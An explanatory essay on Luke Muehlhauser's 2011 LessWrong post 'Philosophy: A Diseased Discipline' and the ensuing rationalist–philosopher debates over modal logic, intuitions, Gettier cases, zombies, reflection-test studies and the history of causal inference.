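# Luke Muehlhauser's "Philosophy: A Diseased Discipline" and the dispute between rationalists and academic philosophers

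## The 2011 post: what it argued and what led to it

In March 2011 Luke Muehlhauser, who then wrote a blog about philosophy and atheism, published the essay *Philosophy: A Diseased Discipline* on LessWrong, an internet forum about reasoning and artificial intelligence. The forum grew out of several hundred blog posts by Eliezer Yudkowsky, and people often call its regular writers and readers rationalists. Yudkowsky co-founded the Singularity Institute, a small non-profit concerned with the safety of future AI, which was later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Muehlhauser headed the institute by late 2012.

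Muehlhauser argued that most academic philosophy is of little use for finding out what is true, and that people with a philosophical problem should turn first to cognitive science, mathematics and AI. The essay focuses on analytic philosophy, the main style in English-speaking universities, which uses explicit argument, definition and logic.

Others had made similar complaints before. Paul Graham, a programmer and investor who had majored in philosophy, argued in *How to Do Philosophy* (2007) that everyday words lose their meaning when people push them too far, and that most philosophical debates are confusions of this sort. He partly blamed Aristotle, who ranked knowledge sought for its own sake above knowledge with a practical use. Graham proposed testing philosophical work by whether it leads readers to do anything differently. The idea of a controlled experiment passes this test, but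 Graham judged that Aristotle's *Metaphysics* fails it.

### Yudkowsky on modal logic

Yudkowsky's standard was narrower than Graham's. In *Against Modal Logics* (2008), he asked whether philosophers' work on possibility and necessity would help someone build a mind out of electronic parts, and answered that it mostly would not.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modal Logic* defines modal logic, in the strict sense, as the study of how "it is necessary that" and "it is possible that" behave in deductions. More loosely, the name covers a family of systems that includes logics of belief, time and obligation. The usual notation adds two symbols to ordinary logic, □ for "necessarily" and ◇ for "possibly", where ◇P means ¬□¬P (it is not necessary that P is false). Logicians commonly interpret these symbols through possible worlds. □P is true at a world if P is true at every world accessible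 from it, and ◇P is true if P is true at at least one of them. Different rules about which worlds are accessible from which yield different logics. If every world is accessible from itself, then □P implies P. A logic of obligation has to drop that rule, because people don't always do what they ought to.

Yudkowsky objected to the idea that any of this explains possibility. Suppose someone tries to analyse the word "could" and ends up with "the set of realizable worlds that follow from a starting world under the laws of physics". "Realizable" now needs the same explanation that "possible" did, and the notation around it gives only an illusion of progress. Yudkowsky called this failure a "bounce". He thought philosophers' modal logics failed in the same way, using formal symbols to stand in for algorithms that philosophers' brains run but that nobody has identified.

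He wanted reductionism instead, the view that everything, minds included, consists of simple physical parts, and that a good explanation describes things in terms of those parts. There is one actual world, and as he put it, "I can't order a possible transistor." If a mind thinks about possibility, some process inside it must label some of its representations "possible" because the label helps it predict or choose. A chess program, for example, is deterministic and will play exactly one move, but it has to list the moves it "could" play before it can compare them, and anyone who reads the code can see what "could" means there. Rationalists call this kind of explanation dissolving a question. They explain which mental process makes the question seem deep, until it is no longer puzzling, and don't have to choose among the traditional answers.

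Yudkowsky also complained that philosophy was too slow for AI design. He wrote that it "doesn't resolve things, it compiles positions and arguments", and the field was still debating zombies (imaginary beings physically identical to people but without experience). An AI designer has to settle on an answer, build it, and then learn, "possibly fatally", whether it was right.

He did make exceptions. He praised the computer scientist Judea Pearl for giving causality a mathematical structure and the physicist Julian Barbour for reducing time to something that isn't time. Among philosophical works he singled out *Good and Real* by Gary Drescher, an AI researcher turned philosopher, though he had stopped reading in the first chapter to write down his own ideas first. From the little he knew of Daniel Dennett's books, he thought Dennett was attempting the right sort of thing, and he briefly mentioned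 Derek Parfit. He claimed that good work exists but that nobody has collected it, so an AI researcher would have to search the whole field to find it.

Several readers answered that he had misunderstood what modal logics are for. One compared them to non-Euclidean geometries, arguing that they are formal systems with different axioms and that having many of them is no embarrassment. Another forum member later pointed out that engineers who verify hardware and software use modal logics all the time. For instance, a temporal logic can express the requirement that every request to a chip eventually gets a response, and a program can then check whether a design meets that requirement. This is a good defence of modal logic but a weaker defence of the philosophers, since the same member noted that the standard technical books on the subject didn't cite Alvin Plantinga, who wrote a well-known philosophical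 work on necessity.

Another reply, probably a stronger one, is that a modal logic describes how "possible" and "necessary" behave, and any algorithm offered as the explanation would have to satisfy that description. The logic would then be something like a specification, and the algorithm Yudkowsky wanted would be its implementation, so the two would not compete. His criticism would still apply to a philosopher who mistook the specification for an explanation, but he didn't quote one who had. In *Seq Rerun: Against Modal Logics*, a thread in which forum members reread the post, a commenter asked whether the argument also counted against Yudkowsky's favourite example, Pearl's theory, which takes mechanisms and interventions as given. If the world consists of computation, the arrows in a causal diagram need reducing just as much as possibility does.

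AI researchers had also disagreed about this. John McCarthy, one of the founders of the field, argued in *Modality, Si! Modal Logic, No!* (1997) that AI needs modal notions because an artificial agent must reason about what it and others know, believe, want and owe. He thought the existing modal logics were too limited for many of these purposes, but he acknowledged that he had no proof and hoped modal logicians would take up his examples. His position is close to Yudkowsky's practical conclusion, though McCarthy did not fault a whole discipline.

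The economist Robin Hanson, who shared the blog where the post first appeared, replied more briefly that if Yudkowsky could do better, he should show it, along with a tradition that could continue itself. Yudkowsky conceded that if he were trying to found a tradition, he would formalise his posts and publish them in journals. Muehlhauser took up that task in 2011.

### The diagnosis

Muehlhauser wrote his essay after a long public argument with Yudkowsky over the value of mainstream philosophy. Readers had heavily upvoted his recent defence of the philosophers who follow W. V. Quine, as well as his list of useful results from mainstream philosophy. He wanted to correct the impression that he and Yudkowsky disagreed strongly. He suspected that he agreed with Yudkowsky on the subject more than most of the forum did.

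Muehlhauser warned readers to expect broad generalisations. He wrote that continental and postmodern philosophers often don't even try to be clear or rigorous, and use science and mathematics to "prove" things unrelated to the data or the equations. He considered analytic philosophy clearer and better with science, but only slightly better at avoiding three faults: "magical categories", confusions of language, and hypotheses that appeal to something outside nature. "Magical category" is Yudkowsky's term for a word that people treat as a simple label, although the brain does a great deal of hidden work to apply it.

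Worse, in his view, the central tool of analytic philosophy is intuition, a judgment about a case that seems true without being inferred from anything else. He says philosophers who rely on it show "a near-total ignorance of how brains work", because intuitions are the output of cognitive algorithms and nobody should trust the output without knowing something about the algorithm. The essay gives little argument for this claim.

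Muehlhauser also criticised the philosophers he likes, the Quinean naturalists, who hold that philosophy is continuous with science and has no separate source of knowledge. He granted that many of them understand what he called the basics, for example that things consist of atoms, that many questions dissolve, and that human brains are full of bias and are no "a priori truth factory". Yet he found a lower signal-to-noise ratio in their work than in behavioural economics, cognitive neuroscience, AI or statistics, and offered seven hypotheses to explain why.

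Muehlhauser's estimate that 95% of philosophy is no use to him needs checking before the explanations for it do. It is an impression based on his own thousands of hours of reading. He took no sample and did not define "useful". A fair test would be to draw papers at random from philosophy journals and from journals in the fields he prefers, and have readers score both sets against a standard fixed in advance.

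Two of his hypotheses concern what philosophers think their work should be. He proposed that many had picked up from the later Wittgenstein the idea that philosophy ought to be useless, so that anything useful must belong to some other subject. His only evidence was an anecdote from the philosopher Michael Bishop, who reported that colleagues commonly complained that his 2004 book was too useful. A survey could measure how widespread this attitude is, but could hardly show whether Wittgenstein caused it. Muehlhauser also thought philosophers were abnormally attached to the past, and said that even naturalists were reinterpreting Hume and Dewey "yet again". This is the easiest of his seven hypotheses to test, since a citation database can be used to compare the average age of references across disciplines. But old references would not show that the attachment does harm.

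Muehlhauser suggested that naturalists adjust the traditional ideas they learned as students, when they should sometimes discard them all and start again from linguistics, physics and cognitive science. His own examples give mixed support for this. Pearl's work on causality, which he called triumphant, built on philosophers' earlier accounts. Yudkowsky worked mostly alone and looked up the standard positions afterwards, but philosophers and rationalists disagree about whether he made progress. Muehlhauser added that many naturalists have no training in cognitive science or AI. He thought cognitive science mattered because philosophers think with their brains, and AI because "you can't write confused concepts or non-natural hypotheses in a programming language". The claim about programming is too strong, because programmers can and do give confused concepts clear-looking variable names, which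 is roughly the mistake Yudkowsky accused modal logicians of making. Philosophers' CVs would show how many have training in these fields. One could then check whether scientists cite those philosophers more, though people who choose to study cognitive science may have been different to begin with.

The remaining causes Muehlhauser gave concern incentives and the use of time. Because so many colleagues reject the basics, naturalists spend their careers finding new arguments that people consist of atoms and that intuitions don't override science. One could test this by sorting a sample of their papers into those that defend naturalism and those that assume it and address something else. Journals also favour established debates. Muehlhauser claimed that a paper on whether intuitions help with Gettier problems, which are puzzles about the definition of knowledge, has a better chance of acceptance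 than one on how a superintelligent machine could keep its goals while it rewrites itself millions of times. Acceptance rates by topic would help test this, if journals released them and one could adjust for the quality of the submissions. Graham had made a related point about tenure, which he thought rewards humanities scholars for conclusions too vague or too narrow for a committee to dispute.

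The seventh hypothesis is that even the useful work of naturalists is often behind the cutting edge, which restates the problem without explaining it. Muehlhauser's example was a paper by David Chalmers on the "intelligence explosion", the idea that machines able to design better machines would set off runaway improvement. He called the paper the best summary available but thought a 2008 debate between Hanson and Yudkowsky had gone further.

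### The remedy

Muehlhauser wrote that many important problems are fundamentally philosophical and that "Philosophy itself is unavoidable," so the post's title is not a call to give philosophy up. He named Dennett and Nick Bostrom as philosophers whose work is both good and cutting-edge. He also saw a place for philosophers who keep arguing for atheism and reductionism, because he had been a fundamentalist Christian until he read some of them.

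Muehlhauser advised anyone who wants to contribute to a hard problem, even one that seems philosophical, to look first to mathematics and science, because they will learn more there than from philosophy. For the standard philosophical positions, they should ask a rationalist who knows the literature, and read only the works that look really useful. He offered himself as one of these guides because he had already spent the years it takes to learn what to skip. In *A reply to Mark Linsenmayer about philosophy* (2013), he argued for studying psychology before doing much philosophy, because philosophers have to rely on their own rationality, which is not trustworthy without training.

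Some readers objected to the word "fundamentally". One suggested that "philosophy" is just a name for questions that no science yet handles properly, and that a question stops feeling philosophical once somebody answers it. Philosophers no longer study the motion of the planets, for example. If so, this weakens the essay's comparison between fields, because philosophy would lose credit for each success when the subject moved to another field.

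The essay ends with eleven rules for writing philosophy, most of which could come from a handbook for graduate students. Muehlhauser advised writers to keep articles under twenty pages, with one or two main ideas, and to open with the context and the goal. He wanted them to use the field's standard terms, or explain what is wrong with those terms before introducing new ones. He also recommended writing simply, with many headings and sentences that guide the reader, always citing the relevant literature, and ending with a summary and suggestions for further research. Before publishing, writers were to get criticism of their drafts from fellow rationalists and format the article attractively. The rule he marked as central is to think like a cognitive scientist and AI programmer, which means looking at one's own intuitions from the outside, as algorithms. He also told writers not to linger over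 "old dead guys" or disputes about words, and to use their rationality training but avoid language unique to LessWrong.

Several of these rules are criticisms of the forum. Yudkowsky had spread his ideas over hundreds of posts in his own vocabulary, and Muehlhauser wrote that he wished they were in standard academic form. Muehlhauser also told readers who can't find earlier work on their topic that they almost certainly haven't looked hard enough. This advice is awkward for the forum because Yudkowsky, its founder, consulted philosophers mainly when he needed to explain something to them.

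In a comment under the essay, a professional philosopher wrote that it was healthy for the forum to mostly ignore the profession, but wanted the profession to benefit from the forum's ideas. The commenter had sent five leading decision theorists Yudkowsky's paper on timeless decision theory, his account of how a rational agent should choose when others can predict its choice. The commenter said that those who replied had clearly not grasped the main idea, and blamed the paper because they were experts in the field. Muehlhauser answered that this was why he was campaigning to have such ideas written up in standard form.

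### Citations in 2025 and 2026

Forum members still link to the essay, usually in passing. One example is a comment on *VDT: a solution to decision theory* (2025), an April Fools' post that recommended making decisions by asking a chatbot which option has the best vibes. The commenter described a shelved plan to score ethical theories against a table of moral dilemmas, as engineers benchmark software, and wrote that in pessimistic moments the "diseased discipline accusation" came to mind, "but that may be unfair and outdated". In June 2025 someone on the Effective Altruism Forum cited the essay to support a remark that much modern philosophy isn't very interesting.

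The essay also came up in May 2025, in a discussion under *The stakes of AI moral status* about whether anyone can make progress on questions whose answers can't be quickly tested against reality. One participant asked if philosophers were all wasting their time. Another answered that this was "not exactly an unheard of position" and gave several links, apparently including one to Muehlhauser. The first replied that all the linked authors were proposing better ways of doing philosophy, which makes little sense if progress is impossible. The 2011 essay does propose better ways of doing philosophy.

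The most recent link is in *Another Look at 'Slack'* (July 2026). "Slack" is a LessWrong term for room to manoeuvre. The post is a shorter version, written for the forum, of a 14,000-word article in a philosophy journal that defended defining slack as the absence of binding constraints on behaviour. An idea from the forum had thus reached the professional literature in standard form, as Muehlhauser had hoped. The post explains that the journal article was in "academic-ese" and had needed to survive a selection process "not optimised for accuracy and understanding".

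## Intuitions as evidence: the cases of knowledge and zombies

Muehlhauser gave little argument in March 2011 for his claim that intuition is a bad central tool. He supplied more that September in *Concepts Don’t Work That Way*, which attacks conceptual analysis, the search for conditions that are each necessary and together sufficient for a concept to apply. Philosophers test proposed conditions against imagined cases, and the best-known concept they have analyzed this way is knowledge.

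### Gettier's coins

Many philosophers once accepted that a person knows something exactly when it is true, the person believes it, and the person is justified in believing it. In 1963 Edmund Gettier published two counterexamples in a three-page paper. In one, Smith and Jones have applied for the same job. The company's president has told Smith that Jones will get it, and Smith has counted ten coins in Jones's pocket. Smith concludes that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. In fact Smith will get the job, and he also happens to have ten coins in his pocket. His belief is true and he has good reasons for it, but most philosophers judge that he doesn't know it.

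They treat this judgment roughly as a chemist treats an instrument reading. Smith meets all the conditions but lacks knowledge, so the conditions aren't sufficient and the definition needs a repair. One repair adds that the person must not have reasoned from anything false, which rules Smith out because he relied on the false belief that Jones would be hired. In another case, Henry drives through a district where the locals have put up dozens of fake barn fronts. He happens to look at the only real barn and thinks "that's a barn". Henry hasn't reasoned from a falsehood, yet many philosophers deny that he knows it's a barn. So the definition needs another repair, and philosophers have continued to propose repairs and counterexamples for decades.

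*Great Minds Do Not Think Alike*, a paper on how philosophers reason, lists Herman Cappelen and Timothy Williamson among those who deny that any of this rests on intuition. They have a point about Gettier, who gave a reason for his verdict, namely that Smith never counted the coins that make his belief true. But a reader still has to judge that this disqualifies the belief as knowledge, and it's hard to say what that judgment rests on if not intuition.

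Muehlhauser's objection came from psychology. In the 1970s Eleanor Rosch found that people rate some members of a category as better examples than others, such as robins over penguins for "bird", and recognise the better examples faster. This would be odd if the brain stored a checklist for "bird", since robins and penguins would both pass it. Psychologists proposed instead that people store something like a typical example or a loose cluster of features. Muehlhauser quoted the psychologist Gregory Murphy, who wrote that Rosch's work "essentially killed the classical view" of concepts as definitions. He concluded that philosophers have been using their intuitions to look for definitions that aren't there, which would explain why they have not produced one successful, non-trivial analysis in over a century.

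The step from Rosch's findings to that conclusion is weaker than it looks. In 1983 Sharon Armstrong, Lila Gleitman and Henry Gleitman found that people rate 3 as a better odd number than 447, although "odd number" has a perfect definition and the same people know that a number can't be slightly odd. So graded ratings don't show that a definition is missing. Legislators also write definitions that work. In one textbook version, a person is guilty of handling stolen goods if they possessed the goods, someone had previously stolen them, and the person knew it. (The last condition uses the concept of knowledge, so a court could in principle meet a Gettier case of its own.)

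More importantly, a philosopher may be asking about knowledge itself rather than anyone's stored concept of it. People's stored concept of gold is probably something yellow and shiny, but gold is precisely defined as the element with 79 protons in each nucleus, and psychology has no bearing on that definition. If knowledge is like gold, Muehlhauser's argument doesn't apply to the philosopher's question.

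The problem with this defence is that chemists discovered gold's 79 protons through experiments, not by asking each other what they would call gold in imaginary cases. If knowledge is a real feature of the world, with a nature that ordinary speakers may be wrong about, then philosophers have a reason not to rely on speakers' verdicts about Smith. Hilary Kornblith, a naturalist, accepts this consequence. He studies knowledge through research on animal behaviour and treats it as true belief that an animal's faculties reliably produce. Philosophers who want to keep the verdicts as their main evidence are closer to studying the shared concept of knowledge, and Rosch's findings do count against expecting a neat definition of that concept.

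Muehlhauser's claim was more limited than many readers supposed. He told them that he often stipulates necessary and sufficient conditions himself and had not called such definitions impossible. He objected to people searching their intuitions for a definition they assume is already there. The century of failed analyses is probably better evidence for his view than the psychology, because it counts against the method whatever its target is.

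Even a successful analysis would face an old puzzle, raised in the comments under *Philosophy*. A correct analysis seems only to repeat what the concept already meant, and so to be trivial. Eugene Mills wrote that this makes philosophers look shallow for pursuing trivialities and stupid for so rarely finding one. He defended them by accepting that correct analyses are trivial.

### From analysis to engineering

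Jonathan Livengood, a philosopher of science who read LessWrong as a graduate student, described the history of the practice in an interview for the forum. In Plato's early dialogues, someone defines piety or courage, Socrates finds a counterexample, and they revise the definition, repeating this until they tire and leave. Livengood thought Socrates was trying to describe a thing in the world, much as Newton did with gravity, and was wrong to assume that an abstract object called piety exists. Twentieth-century philosophers such as Rudolf Carnap instead studied how people use the word "piety". Livengood considered this a serious advance because one can study how people use a word without assuming that it names anything.

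This complicates the account rationalists tend to give. The forum post *Conceptual Engineering*, from June 2020, argues that conceptual analysts implicitly commit themselves to some structure in the world behind each concept, while people stretch their concepts through metaphor and generalisation from early childhood. Its author admitted that this history might be unfair to the analysts, and credited Livengood with the objection.

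Conceptual engineers ask what a concept should be, given what people want to do with it. They can keep a useful definition that conflicts with some intuitions, so a counterexample alone does not refute it. Livengood's interviewer brought up verificationism, the view that a statement is meaningful only if some observation could bear on it. Technical counterexamples defeated A. J. Ayer's version of this view. Livengood said the idea is still mostly right and encourages good habits. He agreed with the interviewer's suggestion to read Ayer's criterion as a proposal about how to use "meaningful". He also agreed that philosophers should reconsider older conclusions about truth and knowledge that rested on counterexamples. The best example he could give was the work of Joseph Halpern, a computer scientist who has written books on knowledge and on causation.

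Knowledge could get the same treatment. An engineer might keep "justified true belief" for most purposes and accept that it gives an odd result about Smith, or might write one definition for courts and another for laboratories. But this risks changing the subject. Telling someone that a different concept would be more useful doesn't answer their question about whether Smith knows who will get the job.

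David Chalmers took up conceptual engineering in *What is Conceptual Engineering and What Should It Be?* (2020), where he argued for a broad understanding of it and wrote that he was "officially committed to definitions being rare in philosophy". He is also the best-known defender of the argument from zombies. So a philosopher can give up the search for definitions, as Muehlhauser wanted, and still draw large conclusions from what seems conceivable.

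### The argument with Richard Chappell

Philosophers use zombies, physical duplicates of people that lack experience, to argue against physicalism, the view that everything is physical. Let P stand for all the physical facts about our world and Q for the fact that somebody is conscious. The first premise is that one can coherently conceive of P without Q. The second is that whatever one can coherently conceive is possible in the widest sense. Together they imply ◇(P ∧ ¬Q). Physicalism requires that the physical facts guarantee the rest, or □(P → Q). These formulas contradict each other, so physicalism is false if the premises are true. The argument requires only a possible world where different laws link matter and mind, and Chalmers does not think zombies could exist under our laws of nature.

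Richard Chappell, a philosopher who defends this argument, wrote in the comments that it was "ludicrously uncharitable" of Muehlhauser to claim that philosophers fail to understand where their intuitions come from. Philosophers know that their brains produce their judgments, he said, but many deny that a judgment loses its force just because it has a cause in the brain. The two sides could agree on every fact of psychology and still disagree about what those facts imply.

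Muehlhauser answered that the origins of intuitions do undermine most arguments that use them. He also said that a slight majority of philosophers may now think that some part of a person, usually consciousness, isn't made of atoms. That estimate was probably wrong, since in the survey of professional philosophers he cited in 2012, 57% favoured physicalism about the mind and 27% opposed it.

Yudkowsky then accused Chappell of treating the apparent conceivability of zombies as a fact he could access directly, when he should have asked what thought process produced it. Chappell replied that whether zombies are conceivable is a different question from why they seem conceivable. Cognitive science can answer the second question, but he did not believe that it answers the first.

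Another commenter argued that it bears on both. If psychologists can show how people would come to find zombies conceivable even if zombies were incoherent, then the seeming is no longer a reason to believe anything. On the forum's usual definition, an observation is evidence for a claim if it is more likely when the claim is true than when it is false. In symbols, the weight of the observation depends on the ratio

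P(zombies seem conceivable | they are) / P(zombies seem conceivable | they are not),

where P now means probability. If the brain would produce the same impression either way, the ratio is 1 and the impression counts for nothing.

A critic therefore has to identify a particular process that would generate this impression whether or not it was correct. Muehlhauser's general point that cognitive algorithms produce intuitions isn't enough, because they also produce the judgment that 7 + 5 = 12. One commenter, following the philosopher Eric Marcus, suggested that people who think they are imagining a zombie are really imagining an ordinary person without imagining that person's experiences. Similarly, it's easy to picture a ball without picturing its colour, but much harder to picture a ball that has no colour. This explanation is plausible, though it came from introspection, which Chappell was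 also using.

Chappell said that his argument against physicalism started with "zombies are conceivable". His critics thought he had inferred this from "people think zombies are conceivable". He argued that people can know some facts without inferring them from anything else, including facts that aren't about their own minds. If every belief needed independent support, nobody could know anything. Anyone asked to justify the claim that people *think* zombies are conceivable would also have to stop giving reasons at some point.

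Chappell accepted the awkward consequence that, if zombies are incoherent, he never conceived of one and never had the evidence he thought he had. The two sides therefore can't agree on the evidence before arguing about what it supports. A commenter sympathetic to Chappell compared him to someone wearing contact lenses that show only red, left on an island where everyone else has been blind from birth. The islanders may have excellent arguments that visual experience is a biased person's delusion, but the castaway still sees red. A critic answered that the castaway should lose a little confidence, though very little if he knows that the islanders are blind. The comparison is generous to Chappell because seeing red is an experience, whereas someone can think carefully for years and still be wrong about whether a description is coherent. Before Fermat's Last Theorem was proved, for example,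 mathematicians could imagine that it was false.

Other commenters argued that something can be conceivable without being possible. A person ignorant of chemistry can conceive that water isn't H₂O, but water could not have been anything else. Chappell replied that this person has conceived of a possible world, where some other substance fills the lakes and comes out of taps, and is only wrong to call that substance water. He thought that consciousness, unlike water, has no gap between how it appears and what it is. He also argued that saying what a chair is suffices to show that a world with our physics but no chairs is incoherent, since atoms arranged that way just are a chair. He said physicalists should do the same for experience, either by defining it through what it does or by showing how physical facts entail it. One critic tried this with a stubbed toe and reported that almost everything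 noticeable about the pain, such as its location and the urge to make it stop, had an obvious counterpart in the nervous system. The critic was not sure that anything else was left to explain, though Chappell would say that the pain itself was.

Chappell stopped discussing knowledge without inference in the thread because his recent comments had received low scores. He took this to mean that further detail would not be worth the community's time. One reader complained that he seemed to be keeping a devastating argument secret. Another replied that the scoring system had discouraged him from sharing it.

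Many philosophers who share Chappell's premise reject his conclusion. In the same survey, which David Bourget and Chalmers ran in 2009, the largest group, about 36% of respondents, said that zombies are conceivable but not possible. They accepted the intuition but denied that it settles anything about the world. Another 23% said that zombies are possible, and 16% said that they aren't conceivable.

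### Whether the argument reaches too far

A later commenter under *Philosophy* applied the same objection to the rationalists' own methods, since logic and probability theory are also products of brains. If people may not trust an intuition until they understand the algorithm behind it, then Euclid did not know any geometry, and Thomas Bayes was not justified in believing his theorem. Neuroscience can't supply that understanding first, because neuroscientists use statistics and deductive logic in every paper. Even the research on bias depends on intuitions about correct reasoning. In Peter Wason's selection task, people see four cards showing A, K, 4 and 7, and must say which ones to turn over to test the rule that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. Most choose A alone, or A and 4. The right answer is A and 7, and Wason could call the others mistakes only because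 he already trusted his own logic.

This defeats the simple version of Muehlhauser's claim. Rationalists can make a better claim, that people should trust a faculty to the extent that they can check it. Muehlhauser hinted at this when he told Chappell that intuitions have a "cross-checking problem". Arithmetic passes many checks, since bridges designed with it stand up and shopkeepers agree about change. The intuition that zombies are possible does badly by this standard, because by definition no observation could distinguish a zombie from a conscious person. A zombie copy of Chappell would also type the same comments for the same physical reasons, a point Yudkowsky had pressed in 2008. The experience under discussion would therefore make no difference to what Chappell typed. Chappell can reply that he has evidence his copy lacks, but he can't point to any effect of that evidence.

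The checking standard is a problem for rationalists too. They prefer simple hypotheses before any data arrive, and they believe that suffering is bad. Past success supports the preference for simplicity only if one already expects the future to resemble the past in simple ways, and it's unclear how to check the judgment about suffering. Muehlhauser accepts some circularity in his 2011 essay, where he says that justification rests in a lens that can see its own flaws. A philosopher who revises some intuitions in light of others could defend that practice in the same way.

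### Testing the philosophers

In 2012 Muehlhauser argued that philosophers need rationality training even more than scientists do. A scientist can often wait for a decisive experiment, but a philosopher usually has to judge from weak evidence, and a biased starting point does more damage when the evidence is weak. He then asked how well philosophers do on the Cognitive Reflection Test, three short problems with tempting wrong answers. In one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs ten cents, but the correct answer is five.

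Muehlhauser reported that people with graduate training in philosophy scored a mean of 1.32 out of 3. He compared this with 2.18 for MIT students, 2.69 for people at a LessWrong meetup, and 1.53 for spectators at a fireworks display by the Charles River.

The 1.32 figure came from a 2010 internet study by Livengood and colleagues, who reached nearly the opposite conclusion. In their sample, people with an undergraduate education averaged 0.65 and people with a graduate or professional education averaged 0.82. Those with graduate philosophy training scored well above both groups, and the advantage remained after the researchers controlled for education. A reader who pointed this out under Muehlhauser's post also noted that most of the comparison scores came from a different study, in which university respondents averaged 1.24, so the two samples were hardly comparable. The philosophy group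 also included anyone who had taken some graduate-level philosophy, and many of those people were probably not philosophers. The meetup's members read a lot about cognitive bias, and some had probably seen the bat-and-ball question before.

In *New Talk*, the cognitive scientist Nick Byrd reported a replication of Livengood's result, using a preregistered analysis, in which people with a doctorate in philosophy were again more reflective. Byrd also found that less reflective philosophers tended towards certain philosophical views, though culture, education, gender and personality partly accounted for some of these links. These findings don't show that studying philosophy makes people reflective, since reflective people may be more likely to choose it.

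Muehlhauser also argued in 2012 that philosophers wrongly assume that other people share their intuitions. The most famous evidence was about Gettier cases. In 2001 Jonathan Weinberg, Shaun Nichols and Stephen Stich asked students at an American university about Bob, who believes his friend Jill drives an American car because she has driven a Buick for years. Thieves have taken the Buick, and Jill has replaced it with another American car. About three quarters of the students with a Western background said Bob only believes this about Jill, as most philosophers would. Majorities of those with East Asian and South Asian backgrounds said he really knows it, but each of those two groups had only about two dozen people.

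The finding didn't hold up. Hamid Seyedsayamdost failed to reproduce it in 2015, as did Minsun Kim and Yuan Yuan separately. In 2017 Edouard Machery, Stich and colleagues found that people in Brazil, India, Japan and the United States mostly shared the philosophers' verdict on Gettier cases, and a follow-up across 23 countries had similar results. Stich had co-written the original paper, and Machery is a prominent critic of philosophy by intuition, so neither had an obvious motive to defend the Gettier judgment. Philosophers can now say with some confidence that the judgment is not peculiar to the West. It could still be wrong, since people everywhere also see the same optical illusions.

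Studies of bias in professional philosophers have held up better. In 2012, Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman found that the order in which philosophers read moral dilemmas, including ones about killing one person to save five, changed their verdicts at least as much as it changed other people's. In 2015 they repeated the work with a forced delay and an instruction to consider other ways of describing the case. Order and wording still influenced philosophers as much as they influenced other academics, and the effects were no smaller among philosophers who claimed expertise on the dilemma in question. These results support Muehlhauser better than the reflection scores do, because they concern the kind of judgment that philosophers use as data. Joachim Horvath and Alex Wiegmann later tested ethicists on five biases and found them slightly less biased than laypeople on some, but still biased.

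## Causation and Quine: what philosophers had already done

Critics of Muehlhauser's essay also replied that philosophers had already done much of what he asked for, and that he and Yudkowsky had either missed it or reinvented it. Causation is the clearest example. Muehlhauser had praised the computer scientist Judea Pearl's work on it. A commenter on *Philosophy* who also worked on causation agreed about Pearl, but pointed out that Muehlhauser hadn't mentioned Peter Spirtes, Clark Glymour and Richard Scheines, three philosophers at Carnegie Mellon University who had developed very similar work at the same time.

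### Seeing and doing

A storm is more likely when a barometer is low, but pushing the needle down by hand does not change the weather. Ordinary probability notation can express the first fact, as P(storm | barometer low), but not the second. Pearl added notation for the second, P(storm | do(barometer low)), where "do" means that someone sets the variable's value.

To calculate such quantities, one draws a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its direct effects. Air pressure has one arrow to the barometer and another to the storm. To represent forcing the needle down, one deletes every arrow into the barometer and leaves the rest of the diagram alone, so that nothing connects the needle to the storm.

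The method matters more when the data mislead. Suppose half of all patients with some disease have a severe case, and doctors give a drug to 80% of the severe cases and 20% of the mild ones. Severe patients recover 50% of the time with the drug and 40% without it, and mild patients 90% and 80%. The drug helps both groups. But 58% of the people who took it recover, against 72% of those who didn't, because doctors gave it mostly to the sickest. If severity (Z) is the only common cause of treatment (X) and recovery (Y), the diagram leads to the formula

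P(Y | do(X)) = Σ P(Y | X, Z) P(Z),

which weights each group by its share of all patients and not by its share of those who took the drug. This gives 70% with the drug and 60% without it. The statistician Andrew Gelman agreed with Pearl that people need qualitative models of which way the arrows point alongside quantitative ones. However, Gelman (2019) did not think the "do" operator makes sense as a general construct.

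All of this assumes somebody has already drawn the arrows. The Carnegie Mellon group mainly asked how far the arrows can be worked out from data. In 1991 Spirtes and Glymour published a method called PC, after their first names. It starts with a line between every pair of variables, then erases the line between any two that are independent, or that become independent when others are held fixed. For example, among days with the same air pressure, the barometer reading doesn't help predict storms, so PC erases the line between them.

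The algorithm can then add some of the arrowheads. Suppose cars fail to start because of a flat battery or an empty tank, and that the two faults are unrelated. Among cars that won't start, a full tank makes a flat battery more likely. The faults are therefore independent across all cars but not among those that won't start. Two causes of a common effect produce this pattern, so the algorithm points both arrows at the failure to start. But A → B → C, A ← B → C and A ← B ← C all imply the same independences, so the algorithm can't tell them apart and leaves those lines without arrowheads.

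PC also relies on the assumptions that no unmeasured variable causes two of the measured ones and that effects don't exactly cancel, and either can fail. A contraceptive pill might raise the risk of blood clots directly but lower it by preventing pregnancy, which itself can cause clots. If the two effects cancelled, the algorithm would erase a real causal link.

The two groups' work overlapped more than this account suggests. Pearl and Thomas Verma also published a way to search for diagrams, and the Carnegie Mellon group worked out how to predict the results of interventions too. Researchers have since developed many other search methods, and according to a recent abstract on PhilPeople, a directory of philosophers, PC is often not the best of them.

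### What the example shows about philosophy

Yudkowsky read Pearl's success differently. In his 2011 debate with Muehlhauser, he described Pearl as an AI researcher from outside the field who solved a problem on which philosophers had made no progress because they didn't think in algorithms. He recalled that most philosophers had then considered causality a mere illusion of correlation. A reader replied that this was plainly wrong. David Lewis and Robert Stalnaker had developed the analysis of counterfactuals, statements about what would have happened otherwise, and Lewis had used it in the 1970s to define causation. Roughly, on his account, one event causes another if the second would not have happened without the first. The philosopher James Woodward had done work much like Pearl's.

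Whether Pearl was first is also unclear. Glymour has claimed that the philosophers gave these diagrams their causal interpretation and found the first correct search algorithms while Pearl was still denying that the diagrams had any such interpretation. Glymour is not neutral, but Pearl partly confirms his account in the preface to *Causality* (2000), where he wrote that he still regarded causality as a useful way of organising probabilities when he began his 1988 book. The Carnegie Mellon group had published its first book on discovering causal structure in 1987. Muehlhauser himself said in December 2012 that *Causality* had built on the group's work.

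This counts against Muehlhauser's advice to make philosophy one of the last places to look. A mathematics student three chapters into Pearl's book had known of nobody in the field besides Pearl, and thanked the commenter for the names. The advice to ask a well-read rationalist would not have helped either, since Muehlhauser was himself a well-read rationalist and his essay left those names out.

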